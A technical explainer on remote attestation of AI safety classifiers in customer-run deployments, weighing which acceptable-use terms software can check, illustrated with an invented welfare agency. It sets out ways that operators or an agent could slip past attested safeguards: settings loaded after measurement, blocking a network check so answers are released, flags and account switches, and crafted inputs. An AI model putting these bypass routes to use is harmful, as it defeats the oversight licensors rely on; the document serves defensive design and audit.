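# Attesting AI safeguard code and enforcing acceptable use: what each can show

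## What is attested and what an acceptable-use policy asks for

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which software it has loaded. An acceptable-use policy lists the uses that an AI model's owner forbids or restricts. When a model runs on machines its owner does not control, the owner wants assurance that the customer follows the policy. Attestation provides signed evidence about the customer's machines, but how much assurance this gives varies considerably between items of the policy.

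It is becoming common for AI companies' models to run on customers' premises. NVIDIA says that AI companies have mostly protected their models by serving them from the cloud, but many customers want to process data only in places they control. According to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), Amazon Web Services is now making models from Anthropic and OpenAI available inside customers' own data centres. Google Cloud also offers its Gemini models on customers' premises, using NVIDIA hardware with "confidential computing", which processes data in hardware-isolated memory.

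### From encrypted weights to a running model

The model owner licenses the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), the operator runs the machines, and end users send the requests. The owner's first worry is theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. The remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the operator cannot read or alter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adds that even the machine's operating system cannot access that memory, and that the hardware switches off debugging tools inside the TEE.

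NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps that the owner takes first under a licence of this kind. The owner's engineers build an image, a single package that can hold the operating system, the program that serves the model, the safety classifier and all their settings. They encrypt the weights and record the image's measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into a TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing one character of the data gives a different hash. On AMD's version of the technology, which *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains, the hash is 384 bits long. The owner enters the measurement as a reference value, meaning one that it has decided in advance to accept, and instructs a key service to give the decryption key only to a machine whose measurement matches.

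The operator then starts the image on its own hardware, and the processor hashes the image as it loads. This hash is the measurement. A checking service sends the machine a new random number, and the machine returns a report containing the measurement and that number, signed with a key that traces to secrets the manufacturer fused into the chip. This exchange is called remote attestation. The random number prevents an operator from replaying a report saved when the right software was running.

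If the signature is genuine and the measurement matches, the service releases the key that decrypts the weights, a step called key release. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the report also contains the TEE's public key. The service uses it to encrypt the decryption key, so the operator can relay that key but cannot read it. The weights are then decrypted inside the TEE, and the model starts taking requests. From then on, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the operator's machine keeps the model service running but cannot read the weights, prompts or answers.

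*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out internet engineers' common vocabulary for attestation and includes almost exactly this arrangement among its use cases. It also says that attestation can show a system to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'". Whoever writes the reference values decides what counts as good. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) puts it for a public funding body, a passed check gives the owner evidence that the remote machine started the approved software in a genuine TEE.

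### What a safety classifier does with a request

A safety classifier is a model or rule set that scores prompts or outputs for prohibited content. Other software compares the score with a threshold, and the system blocks the request or output if the score meets or exceeds it.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives an example using Jev, a classifier that returns the probability that a text is harmful. In one set-up, the researchers blocked every prompt scoring 0.5 or more before it reached the language model. In another, they let prompts below 0.3 straight through and blocked those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the language model wrote an answer, Jev scored the answer, and the system released it only if the score was below 0.5. So a prompt scoring 0.6 is blocked in the first set-up but may well get a reply in the second.

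A licensor therefore learns little from a classifier's name. A claim about the safeguard must also specify the thresholds, the enforcement point (where the software allows or blocks a request), and the data visible there. A classifier that reads only the prompt cannot catch an answer that is more harmful than the prompt. One that reads both still has no information about the user unless the system passes it along.

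A classifier's miss rate is the share of prohibited requests it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of permitted requests it blocks.

### What an acceptable-use policy is and whom it binds

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collects the policies of 30 model developers and counts 127 distinct restrictions. Some restrict content, such as malware or harassment, and others restrict a domain or manner of use, such as surveillance or posting text online with no human involved. Developers make these restrictions legally binding by writing them into terms of service or the licence for the weights.

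Klyman distinguishes an acceptable-use policy, which governs what users do, from a model behaviour policy, which governs what the model does. A safety classifier is one way of imposing a model behaviour policy. The two kinds of policy overlap, but the developers' own documents treat them separately. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that the company's real-time safeguards may block some outputs, but that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A user can also break the policy without triggering a block.

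Anthropic's policy applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who reach its models through a cloud provider and the end users of other firms' applications. But a policy may not be legally enforceable against everyone it covers. Klyman notes that for weights anyone can download, it is unclear whether copyright protects them at all, and the developer has few ways to see what people do with them. An owner who ships encrypted weights is in a stronger position because it has a contract with a known operator and a say over the conditions for key release. The contract binds the operator directly, but applies to the operator's staff mainly through the rules the operator imposes on them.

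Anthropic enforces its policy on its own services by detection and monitoring, and can throttle, suspend or terminate a user's access. In NVIDIA's on-premises design, though, the model owner sees neither inputs nor outputs, so it gives up the view of traffic that ordinary enforcement depends on. This confidentiality is much of what the customer is paying for.

### A health and welfare agency with six terms

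An invented case will serve to test claims of enforcement. A national health and welfare agency licenses the weights of a large language model and runs them in its own data centre, inside TEEs. It handles one million requests a day, from caseworkers, clinicians and other staff. The agency is the operator, its staff are the end users, and the licence contains six terms:

1. The agency runs only the named model version, with only the named tools.
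2. Nobody uses the model for help with biological weapons.
3. Nobody uses it to produce fraudulent messages.
4. Only licensed clinicians ask it prescribing questions.
5. Nobody uses it to track individuals without a legal basis.
6. A person reviews every benefits decision.

The first term is a technical condition of the licence. The other five closely resemble rules in the policies now in force at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies forbid biological weapons and fraud, so the terms on those subjects hardly differ from theirs. On medicine, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a recommendation about treatment or dose before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbids tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The agency's medical term instead concerns who asks the question,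 which is simpler to establish than who is responsible for the answer.

A government customer's terms differ most from the standard text in how they treat tracking. Anthropic's general rule depends on the consent of the person tracked, and OpenAI's depends on that person's authorisation. A welfare agency investigating false claims may have statutory powers that need no consent, which is why the fifth term uses the phrase "legal basis". Both companies leave room to negotiate such differences. Anthropic may tailor use restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities, and OpenAI may grant specific partners written exceptions.

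The sixth term is stricter than the published policies it is modeled on, because the agency has promised human review of every decision, including approvals. Anthropic lists eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use and requires review by a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation. However, it waives that review for decisions to grant or continue a benefit, where the law permits. OpenAI requires human review when automated actions materially affect access to essential government services.

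### The five links in a claim of enforcement

Suppose the agency tells the model owner, or a parliamentary committee, that its attested deployment enforces the policy. For that to be true of a given request, five things have to hold:

1. The machine loaded the safeguard.
2. The safeguard ran on this request.
3. It classified the request correctly.
4. Its coverage includes the forbidden use.
5. People then used the output as the policy allows.

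Attestation bears directly on the first. If the hardware hashes the classifier and its threshold, an operator who removes the classifier or loosens the threshold before start-up changes the measurement, and the key service withholds the weights. NVIDIA calls attestation "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable", which is fair for the terms covering which software may hold the weights. But a measurement "is identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it, so the claim is too strong for an acceptable-use policy.

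The second link needs more than a start-up check, because a server can load a classifier and still contain a route to the model that bypasses it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to close this gap. A public safeguard sits inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of an AI agent, and the wrapper runs in a TEE. For each response, the hardware signs a statement containing the wrapper's measurement and a single hash of the input and response. Anyone with the wrapper's source code can compute the expected measurement and check that this safeguard handled this exchange. When the researchers tampered with their own system, the check caught all 10 changes to the safeguard's code, all 100 altered statements and all 100 altered responses.

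Running inside the TEE slowed the safeguards and the agent's responses moderately, by 25 to 38 per cent, and producing each signed statement took about a tenth of a second. One machine producing the statements one after another would need about 27 hours to cover a day of the agency's requests, so the agency would have to spread the work over several machines. In the experiment, the classifier ran on an outside service that the wrapper called over the network. The proof therefore covered the call but not the service that answered it, and the person checking had to take that service on trust.

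The same experiment shows how the third link can fail. One of the safeguards was Llama Guard 3, an older openly available classifier, which the researchers ran on a public set of chat prompts. It missed 46 per cent of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the safe ones. Newer classifiers may do much better, but every miss would still come with a valid proof that the safeguard had run. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise such a proof as proof of safety. They add that a malicious developer can study a public safeguard and craft inputs that defeat it.

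Errors of this kind concern content that the classifier's builders meant it to catch. Coverage, the fourth link, is the range of prohibited uses, languages and formats that they built and tested it to detect. A classifier might score English requests about pathogens almost without error but have no category for tracking people. If a caseworker then asks the agency's model to infer a claimant's movements from payment records, a low score means only that the request does not resemble weapons work. Even a classifier with a tracking category would have difficulty here, because the same request is allowed only with a warrant.

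The last link is outside the machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* leaves it to the customer to decide where outputs go and how long to keep them. In the agency's case, an output might be a recommendation to stop someone's disability payment, and compliance with the sixth term depends on what a caseworker does with it some hours later. The measurement is the same whether the caseworker reads the file and rejects the recommendation or approves forty recommendations in ten minutes.

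## Reading an attestation: what it establishes about a safeguard

On AMD's hardware, the measurement in an attestation report is a string of 96 hexadecimal characters, which either matches the reference value or does not. To learn anything about a safety classifier from a match, the reader needs to know what the processor hashed to produce those characters, and what else in the deployment can affect whether the system blocks a request. A licensor can find out in five steps:

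1. Check that the report is genuine and recent.
2. List everything that can change a block decision.
3. For each item, establish whether the measurement covers it, whether something else ties it to the report, and who can change it after launch.
4. In a test deployment, alter the items one at a time and confirm that the key service withholds the key.
5. Have somebody read the code that the reference value stands for.

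### Checking the report itself

Asad and colleagues point out that a valid signature establishes only that the report came from AMD's hardware. The checker still has to compare the measurement with the reference value, confirm that debugging is off, reject firmware with known flaws, and read a 64-byte field that the software inside the TEE fills in. That field often holds the checker's random number or a hash of the TEE's public key. It can also hold the hash of a longer document that the machine sends with the report, such as a list of the settings in force, but the reliability of that list depends on the software that wrote it.

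According to Asad and colleagues, a report that passes these checks establishes that genuine AMD hardware with particular firmware produced it, that the machine started from a particular set of bytes, and that its software supplied those 64 bytes. The image's owner can also sign an authorisation before launch, and the report then identifies the signing key. Some checkers use this to accept any image from an approved signer, so they don't have to keep a list of exact measurements, which is convenient when an owner releases updates often. But a pass then establishes who approved the software without establishing which version of the classifier is running.

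The hardware can also fail. Asad and colleagues describe a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with this technology. Anyone who has the secret can forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring recent firmware does not stop them. A patch has closed the attack's initial route, but a cautious licensor might still refuse to release keys to any Milan processor.

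In a typical launch, the processor hashes the machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, a small file system used for starting up, the kernel's start-up options and the processor's initial state. The hash leaves out file systems that the machine mounts from disk, code that it downloads, and anything that changes while it runs. A classifier's weights can take up many gigabytes and may well be stored on one of those disks, in which case the hash does not cover the classifier unless the builders have taken a further step.

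The usual step is to put a hash of the disk's contents into the part that the processor does measure. The kernel then checks each block against that hash when reading it. If an operator swaps the classifier's weights, the check fails, and if the operator also changes the expected hash to match, the measurement changes.

Commercial deployments differ in how much they measure. The AI company Cohere offers customers a model service inside TEEs, and according to its *Remote Attestation*, the evidence covers the firmware, the kernel, the program that runs the model, the rules for which software containers may start, and the graphics processor's firmware and driver. That list is thorough for a customer worried about who can read its data, but a licensor asking about a safeguard would still need to know which of those components, if any, contains the classifier and its threshold.

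### Everything that can change a block decision

The classifier's weights and threshold are the obvious items. Most systems also have rule files, such as lists of phrases or web addresses to block. Routing code determines which requests go to the classifier and what happens if the classifier returns no result. Feature flags let engineers turn parts of a program on or off without releasing a new version. The system may also call outside services, and it may treat a request differently depending on who sent it.

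Some classifiers are language models that are prompted with a written policy describing the forbidden uses, along with the text to judge, and return a verdict. One classifier can then serve many customers, including those with unusual terms such as the agency's rule on tracking. However, the weights alone don't determine what the classifier blocks. Suppose the policy forbids requests to infer a person's movements, and somebody adds "unless the request concerns suspected fraud". The weights and the threshold stay the same, but the classifier may now pass most of the requests that the term was meant to stop, since a welfare agency mostly tracks people it suspects of fraud. The policy text therefore needs the same protection as the weights. So does the template that combines the policy with each request, because a careless template may let the classifier read a user's words as part of the policy.

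The inventory for a first draft of the agency's deployment might look like this. The details are invented, but each arrangement is plausible.

| What can change a decision | Where it is kept | Does the attestation cover it? | Who can change it after launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing code | Launch image | Yes, directly | Nobody, unless an attacker exploits a flaw in the running software |
| Threshold of 0.5 | Settings file in the launch image | Yes, directly | Nobody, with the same exception |
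| Classifier weights | Separate disk, whose hash is in the launch image | Yes, through the hash | Nobody, with the same exception |
| Policy text and template | The same disk | Yes, through the hash | Nobody, with the same exception |
| List of known scam phrases | Nightly download, signed by the model owner | Partly: the image fixes the signing key but not the list | The model owner; the operator can hold back updates |
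| Feature flags | File of settings written by the agency's engineers | No | The operator, at any restart |
| Link checker for suspected fraud | A security company's service, reached over the network | Partly: the image fixes the address and the call | The security company |
| User's role, such as clinician | Added to each request by the agency's gateway | No | The operator, on every request |

The first four rows support a claim that the agency loaded a particular safeguard. In each of the other rows, somebody can still change decisions without changing the measurement.

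The phrase list is the easiest to repair. The measured code can require a version number no lower than the last one it accepted, and refuse requests once the list expires. Both checks can fail, because a restarted machine may have lost its record of the last version and the operator may be able to set back its clock. It is safest to move the feature flags into the launch image. If the agency needs to adjust some of them quickly, the measured code could accept only changes that make the safeguard stricter, such as a lower threshold. The user's role has to come from outside the image, which cannot determine who is a clinician. The agency's staff directory could sign the role and the measured code could check the signature, though the directory might still be wrong.

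The link checker has a less obvious weakness, which is that it depends on the network. NVIDIA notes that a platform operator can always block the network, and confidential computing offers no defence against this. Suppose the routing code releases an answer whenever the link checker fails to reply within two seconds. The agency's network staff can then switch off this safeguard by blocking one address, without changing any measured byte. To prevent this, the code must withhold the answer when the check does not complete. A licensor can confirm that it does in the fourth step above, by cutting the connection and seeing whether the system withholds the answer.

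### Settings loaded after the measurement

Meta made the mistake described in the feature-flag row when it built WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features on users' messages inside TEEs so that not even Meta can read them. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system and found 28 issues, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one, the system loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken the measurement. The files contained environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives as it starts, and some of these can make a program load extra code. Malicious code could therefore have run inside the TEE without invalidating its attestation, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*.

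The vulnerability at WhatsApp could have let someone read private messages. In the agency's deployment, the same vulnerability would let an operator load a few lines of code that make the classifier return a score of zero for every request. Trail of Bits' general advice is never to trust data outside the measurement. Where a setting must come from outside, the measured code should accept only the names and values on a fixed list.

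Code, like settings, can be loaded after the measurement is taken. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) examines Venice, a service that encrypts prompts on the user's machine and decrypts them in a TEE. The TEE passes each prompt to another attested machine, and Bednar verified this chain as far as the second machine. But the first TEE builds its own code each time it starts, using files stored from earlier runs, so the measurement does not cover the exact code that handles the decrypted prompt. Such an attestation can be valid and still leave the reader unsure which program is running.

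Large deployments have a similar problem with containers, the packages in which companies usually ship server software. A machine may start dozens of them after launch, but the launch measurement covers only its base system. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes two groups of containers on one machine that run different software but have the same attestation. With only that attestation to check, a key service could give a container without the classifier a key intended for one with it. The company had to add a separate identity for each workload. Its key service now withholds the key even from approved software if someone starts it with different arguments, so the check would also catch a changed threshold if the threshold is set as an argument.

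Another method is to write a policy limiting which containers the operator may start and which commands it may run inside them, and put the policy's hash in the report. On AMD hardware, the hash has its own field, separate from the measurement, so a checker who compares only the measurement would accept a machine whose policy lets the operator open a command line inside the TEE and edit the threshold. Even a checker who reads the right field may not see what the policy allows. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that Trustee, an open-source checking service, passes on only the policy's hash. Their own tool reads the policy and reports the permitted containers and commands, along with the debugging settings. A licensor who has only the hash can check whether it matches that of a policy already reviewed, but cannot tell from a new hash whether the change was harmless.

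### Proof-of-Guardrail and the classifier it called

An inventory covers what was loaded. The wrapper program that Jin and colleagues built around a safeguard adds evidence about each response, for people who talk to an AI agent run by a stranger. The hardware takes the wrapper's measurement, m, before the wrapper loads the developer's private agent, so a user can check m without seeing the agent's confidential instructions. The signed statement for each response contains m and a commitment,

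d = Hash(x, r),

where x is the input and r is the response.

The commitment d ties the proof to one exchange. Without it, a developer could run the safeguard once and show the same statement beside every later answer. The researchers' demonstration on the messaging service Telegram used a weaker version that left out x, so the commitment covered only the response. This omission matters for short answers because they can fit more than one question. If a clinician asks whether a dose is safe and the model replies "Yes, that is within the usual range", the proof would also verify beside a question about ten times the dose.

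The researchers ran three tampering tests, each on a different part of the check. Changing the safeguard's code altered m, changing the signed statement broke the signature, and changing the response meant it no longer matched d. The check caught all three changes, as expected from the cryptography, so the tests mainly confirm that the researchers implemented it correctly. The tests did not include an attempt to bypass the wrapper while it was running.

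Jin and colleagues discuss how this might happen. Their agent can execute commands and is loaded after the measurement. If the wrapper has a flaw, the agent could run a command inside the TEE that bypasses the safeguard, and the proofs would still verify. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting whatever loads late to plain prompts that cannot execute. This matters to the agency because the licence's first term permits only the named tools. The measured image should therefore include the list of tools and the code behind each one.

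Running the classifier took 547 milliseconds on average with the TEE and 421 without it, and producing a response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. A second safeguard, which checks facts by searching the web, took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. Checking a proof took only 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, over 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary small machine, because the TEE has to hold the whole system in memory. That is about $1,700 a year instead of $90, which would be negligible in a national agency's budget.

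These figures are little evidence of the overhead of running a classifier inside a TEE, because the classifier ran outside it and was reached through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests to models hosted elsewhere. The agent's language model was also an outside service. If OpenRouter had switched to a different version of the classifier, or had returned "safe" for everything, m would have been the same and every proof would still have verified. The wrapper can check OpenRouter's security certificate to confirm that it has reached the real service, but the certificate doesn't show which model weights produced the answer.

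Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, take the control of outside calls further with AEGIS, a system that forwards requests to AI companies from inside a TEE. The permitted addresses are part of the measured image, and the operator can choose among them only by name. This would stop an operator from redirecting the agency's link checks to a dummy server that approves everything. But the operator still chooses which customer account each request uses, so if the outside service keeps its filter settings by account, the operator could loosen the filter by switching accounts. Xie and colleagues also assume the outside company is honest, and leave to future work the case where the company proves what it is running.

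It is better to put a safety classifier in the measured image with everything else, or to run it in a second TEE and have the wrapper check that machine's attestation before sending it anything, as Venice's first machine does with the next in its chain. The agency has a further reason to choose one of these arrangements, because a classifier run by an outside company would receive claimants' records in readable form, which defeats much of the purpose of running the model in the agency's own data centre.

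Key release also gives the agency an advantage over Jin and colleagues' users, who have to notice when a stranger's agent replies without proof. The agency's model cannot run outside an approved image, because the weights stay encrypted. If a reviewer establishes that the image's only route to the model passes through the classifier, then every request passes through the classifier as long as the software runs as written. Signing a statement for each of a million daily requests would still help an auditor check a particular exchange, but the agency may not need those statements to show that all requests are classified.

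### Refusing the key and renewing permission

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open format for recording which software may unlock a model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains how this Weight Custody Manifest works. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service both sign the manifest, which identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements. The key service keeps its own record of which manifest is valid, because otherwise an operator could write a more permissive one, sign it with its own keys, and submit it with its request.

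The public example runs two requests against one manifest. The first has an approved measurement, so the service releases the key. The second has a different measurement, representing modified software, and the service refuses because that measurement is not on the accepted list. This is a small version of the procedure's fourth step. The agency's licensor could run the same test on the threshold by raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, rebuilding the image, and checking that the key service refuses to release the key. If the service still releases it, the measurement does not include the threshold, even if the design documents describe it as included.

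The example is weak evidence about real machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the public version runs in a single ordinary program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder for the key. The 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors. OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Anyone planning to rely on the format would have to repeat the exchange on their own hardware.

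For a safeguard, the most useful part of the format is the requirement that the software renew its permission at set intervals or stop serving and erase its key. Suppose the owner learns in March that a simple trick defeats the agency's classifier. If the key were released only once, at start-up, a machine running since January could keep using the old classifier until someone restarted it. With weekly renewal, the owner can remove the old measurement from the list, and the machine must stop within a week unless the agency installs the new image.

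This depends on the old software following the rule. The code that stops the service and erases the key is part of the image, and it needs a clock that the operator cannot tamper with. Siddique warns that a program's change of state does not establish that the key is no longer in the machine's memory. So the licensor should also test the lapse by blocking a renewal and timing how long the model keeps answering.

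### Why a matching measurement says nothing about behaviour

A program that scores every request zero can be measured like any other. If the owner enters its measurement as a reference value, the hardware will attest to the program and the service will release the key. Siddique makes the same point about theft: if the approved software has a function that exports the weights, the attested software has it too.

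Asad and colleagues list five things that an attestation does not prove, and each has a counterpart for safeguards:

- **The code is correct or secure.** The routing code might send only the first 8,000 characters of a long document to the classifier, and the hardware would attest to the bug along with the rest.
- **Nobody has compromised the machine since launch.** The serving program handles input from thousands of users, and one of them might find a flaw that allows changes to the threshold in memory.
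- **The host is behaving properly outside the protected area.** The agency's gateway might label every user a clinician.
- **No information is leaking through side channels,** such as the timing of operations. This threatens the privacy of prompts more than it threatens blocking.
- **The code does what its vendor claims.** If the vendor describes a classifier as detecting fraud in twelve languages, the measurement is no evidence of that.

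Frequent attestation is of limited help in detecting changes made after a machine starts. Cohere tells customers that the result reflects the environment's current state because its software requests new evidence each time it fetches an encryption key. That claim is too strong for the launch measurement. A new report shows that the machine is still responding and which firmware it has now, but it repeats the measurement the processor computed at start-up. Cohere's reports also include registers that software can update as it loads more components. Those would reveal a later change only if the loading software recorded it, and an intruder who controlled the machine would have no reason to do that.

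### What published source and reproducible builds add

Only a licensor who wrote the image knows what the reference value stands for. The agency cannot tell what the image does with the agency's data, and a parliamentary committee has to rely on what both parties say. NVIDIA's design explicitly does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider, so the agency has its own reasons to want an outside check.

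Publishing the source code helps only if people can connect it to the measurement. That requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets the same bytes. A timestamp in one file or an unspecified library version is enough to change the measurement. Cohere says that its image is open source and reproducible, and it publishes the expected measurements as signed releases. An independent party can rebuild the image and confirm that the measurements match the published code.

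Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how users' phones check the measurement against a public ledger kept by a third party. The ledger makes it hard to give one user different software from everybody else without leaving a trace. But according to Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), outsiders could not reproduce the image, which hindered independent review. They could see that a measurement was on the ledger but could not confirm which source code had produced it.

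Once the source and the measurement are connected, somebody still has to read the source. Xie and colleagues kept the part of AEGIS that handles readable requests to 851 lines so that a customer could review it. They planted ten violations of the system's security rules and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One found all ten and the other found eight. This is encouraging for a program of that size, although the agents were looking for planted faults. Xie and colleagues accept that their audit rests on review, not proof, and that a malicious author might still get something past it. An image that contains an operating system, a model server and a classifier is far larger. The agency could ask its licensor to put the routing code and the block decision in a small separate component, so that a reviewer can concentrate on the lines that matter most.

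NVIDIA suggests that the parties can often agree without full access to each other's code, using signed software, measured builds and agreed rules for logging and network access. It adds that deployments needing high assurance may still call for source review or an outside audit, particularly of code that handles customers' data. The agency's deployment surely needs high assurance. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could read the code, rebuild the image and publish only the resulting measurement. The public would have to trust the auditor, but the owner would not have to publish code that attackers could use to practise defeating the safeguard.

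Reviewers can't check the classifier's weights by reading them, as they can with code. They can follow the routing code and see that a request scoring 0.6 against a threshold of 0.5 gets no answer. But the classifier is a file of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them whether a scam message in Portuguese will score 0.6 or 0.2. Publishing the file's hash lets people confirm that the agency runs the same classifier that somebody else tested. People have to measure its miss rate by testing it, and the test may run inside a TEE so that the hardware signs the result.

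## Sorting acceptable-use terms by whether software can check them

A test can measure how often a classifier misses scam messages in Portuguese, but some breaches of an acceptable-use policy leave no trace in anything the classifier reads. Before measuring error rates, a licensor should therefore ask whether a program could detect that a request breaks a given term, using only the information available at the enforcement point.

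The information visible to the software, v, usually consists of the prompt, the output, the conversation so far, data about the account, some counters and a clock. Software can check a term exactly only if a permitted request never has the same v as a forbidden one. If two such requests have the same v, any rule the software applies will block both or release both. A better classifier reduces errors caused by misreading v, but not those caused by facts missing from v.

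The agency's rule that it runs only the named model version passes this test, because software can compare the hash of the weights with that of the licensed version. Its rule that a person reviews every benefits decision fails, because the review happens after the model has answered. The other four terms are harder to place, but some results from decades of computer security research on the general problem help.

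### What a monitor can prevent

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which policies a program can enforce by watching another program's steps and halting it just before a violation. Firewalls work this way, and so does software that withholds an answer when a classifier's score is too high. In Schneider's simplest example, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitoring program only has to record whether a file has been read and, if so, halt any attempt to send.

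A monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. It must be possible to judge each run of the system without comparing it with other runs. The judgement cannot depend on later events, since the monitor has no information about them. And every violation must become definite after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three conditions a safety property, a term unrelated to AI safety.

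Bans on discrimination are hard to enforce with software checks because detecting a violation often requires comparing runs. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for its Llama 3 models forbids discrimination in the provision of housing, credit and other economic benefits. Suppose an agency's model recommends refusing a claim. Checking whether it would have recommended the same for an otherwise identical claimant of another ethnicity requires a second run. A tester can run both versions, but a monitor watching live requests has only the original run.

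Whether a monitor can detect or prevent a breach of the agency's human-review rule depends on the rule's wording. If the rule requires only that a person review each decision, the monitor can never establish a breach, because the review might still happen later. Adding a 48-hour deadline makes a breach definite, but the monitor still cannot prevent it because, as Schneider notes of a similar rule, nothing can stop time from passing. A monitor can enforce a third wording, "no decision letter goes out until a reviewer has signed", by holding the letter. However, the monitor would have to control the system that sends letters, which the model server does not, and a signature is weak evidence that the reviewer read the file.

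Schneider's conditions are necessary for a rule to be enforceable, but not sufficient. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives conditions that are necessary and sufficient, by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Roughly, a rule is enforceable only if every violation happens at a step the monitor could have blocked. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three units of time after a failure. It cannot prevent the failure or make time pass faster, but it can refuse the logins. A rule that a delivery must follow every request within three units of time meets Schneider's conditions but is unenforceable, because when the time runs out there is no action left for the monitor to refuse.

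Basin and colleagues classify changes to a user's role as events that most systems can observe but not control. This fits the agency's fourth term well. The model server cannot stop a medical board from suspending a clinician, but once it receives notice of the suspension, it can refuse that clinician's prescribing questions.

They also require that an enforcement mechanism stop every violation and never stop a permitted run. A miss rate or false alarm rate above zero breaks this requirement, so a classifier does not strictly enforce a ban on fraud. The software enforces a different rule, such as "release nothing that scores 0.5 or more", and attestation can fully support a claim about that rule.

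A monitor can avoid misses by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider shows that doing so also enforces the original rule, though it also blocks things the original allows. The agency could prevent the model from writing fraudulent payment messages by blocking every message that mentions a payment, but then caseworkers could not use the model to tell claimants that their money is on the way.

Schneider also warns about translating an ordinary sentence into a rule that software can apply. A ban on sending messages works only if the rule's author has found every way to send one, including some "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An AI model with tools can send messages in many ways. If the agency forbids the model to pass claimants' records to outsiders, the rule must cover the search tool as well as the email tool, because a search query can contain a claimant's name and diagnosis.

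### Duties that nobody can observe

Much of an acceptable-use policy concerns what people do with an output once they have it. Researchers on usage control study the same problem for data, asking how a provider can limit what recipients do with a file. *On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) sorts such duties by whether the program that grants access can observe them. The program can observe a duty to pay a fee within 30 days, because the payment reaches it, but not a duty to use the data "only for statistical analysis", because the recipient does the analysis on its own computers and sends no message about it. Limits on purpose in an AI licence have the same form as this second duty.

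Whether a duty is observable depends on who is looking. In one of Hilty and colleagues' examples, an agency that receives a citizen's record must notify the citizen when it uses the record. The citizen can see whether the notice arrives, but the agency that supplied the record cannot. Anthropic similarly requires that people who are the subject of a high-risk AI recommendation be told that AI helped produce it. If a caseworker tells a claimant this by telephone, the claimant knows the agency complied, but the model server has no record of it.

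The same three researchers divided duties further in *Distributed Usage Control* (2006). Some duties are controllable, so the provider can prevent a breach. Others are observable, so the provider can detect a breach and respond to it, much as police cannot stop drivers from running a red light but can install a camera and fine them. For the rest, the provider can only trust the recipient. *Distributed Usage Control* stresses that whether a duty is controllable depends on the mechanisms available, and names trusted hardware as one of them. Attestation therefore makes more duties controllable for a model owner, but only duties about what the software does.

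When nobody can observe whether a duty has been met, *Distributed Usage Control* suggests substituting a weaker duty that can be observed. For instance, a provider may not be able to see that a file is gone, but may be able to see that the recipient's computer ran the delete command. Because the provider intends to penalise people for breaching the weaker duty, a breach of it has to prove a breach of the original, even if some violations are missed. Schneider's stricter rule does the reverse. It is meant for blocking, so it should catch every violation, even if it also stops some innocent requests. Anyone who drafts a substitute for an uncheckable term therefore needs to decide whether it will be used for blocking or for penalties.

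Later work adds that one rule may depend on events in several systems. Kelbert and Pretschner's *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control* gives the example of a rule that no more than three employees may ever read a document. If the agency limits each caseworker to 100 record searches a day but spreads requests over five machines that each keep their own count, a caseworker could make 500.

### Five classes of term

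Facts about the deployment are the easiest to check. They include the model version, the tools it can call, the maximum length of an answer and whether the software labels its text as AI-generated. The software either has these properties or lacks them, and a reader of the attestation can check them exactly if the measurement covers the relevant code and settings. Request limits are also easy to check if the machines share a counter and have a clock the operator cannot change.

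Content terms forbid particular kinds of text, such as malware or instructions for making weapons. Software has the essential information to check these terms because v contains the text, but it has to interpret the text and will sometimes make mistakes.

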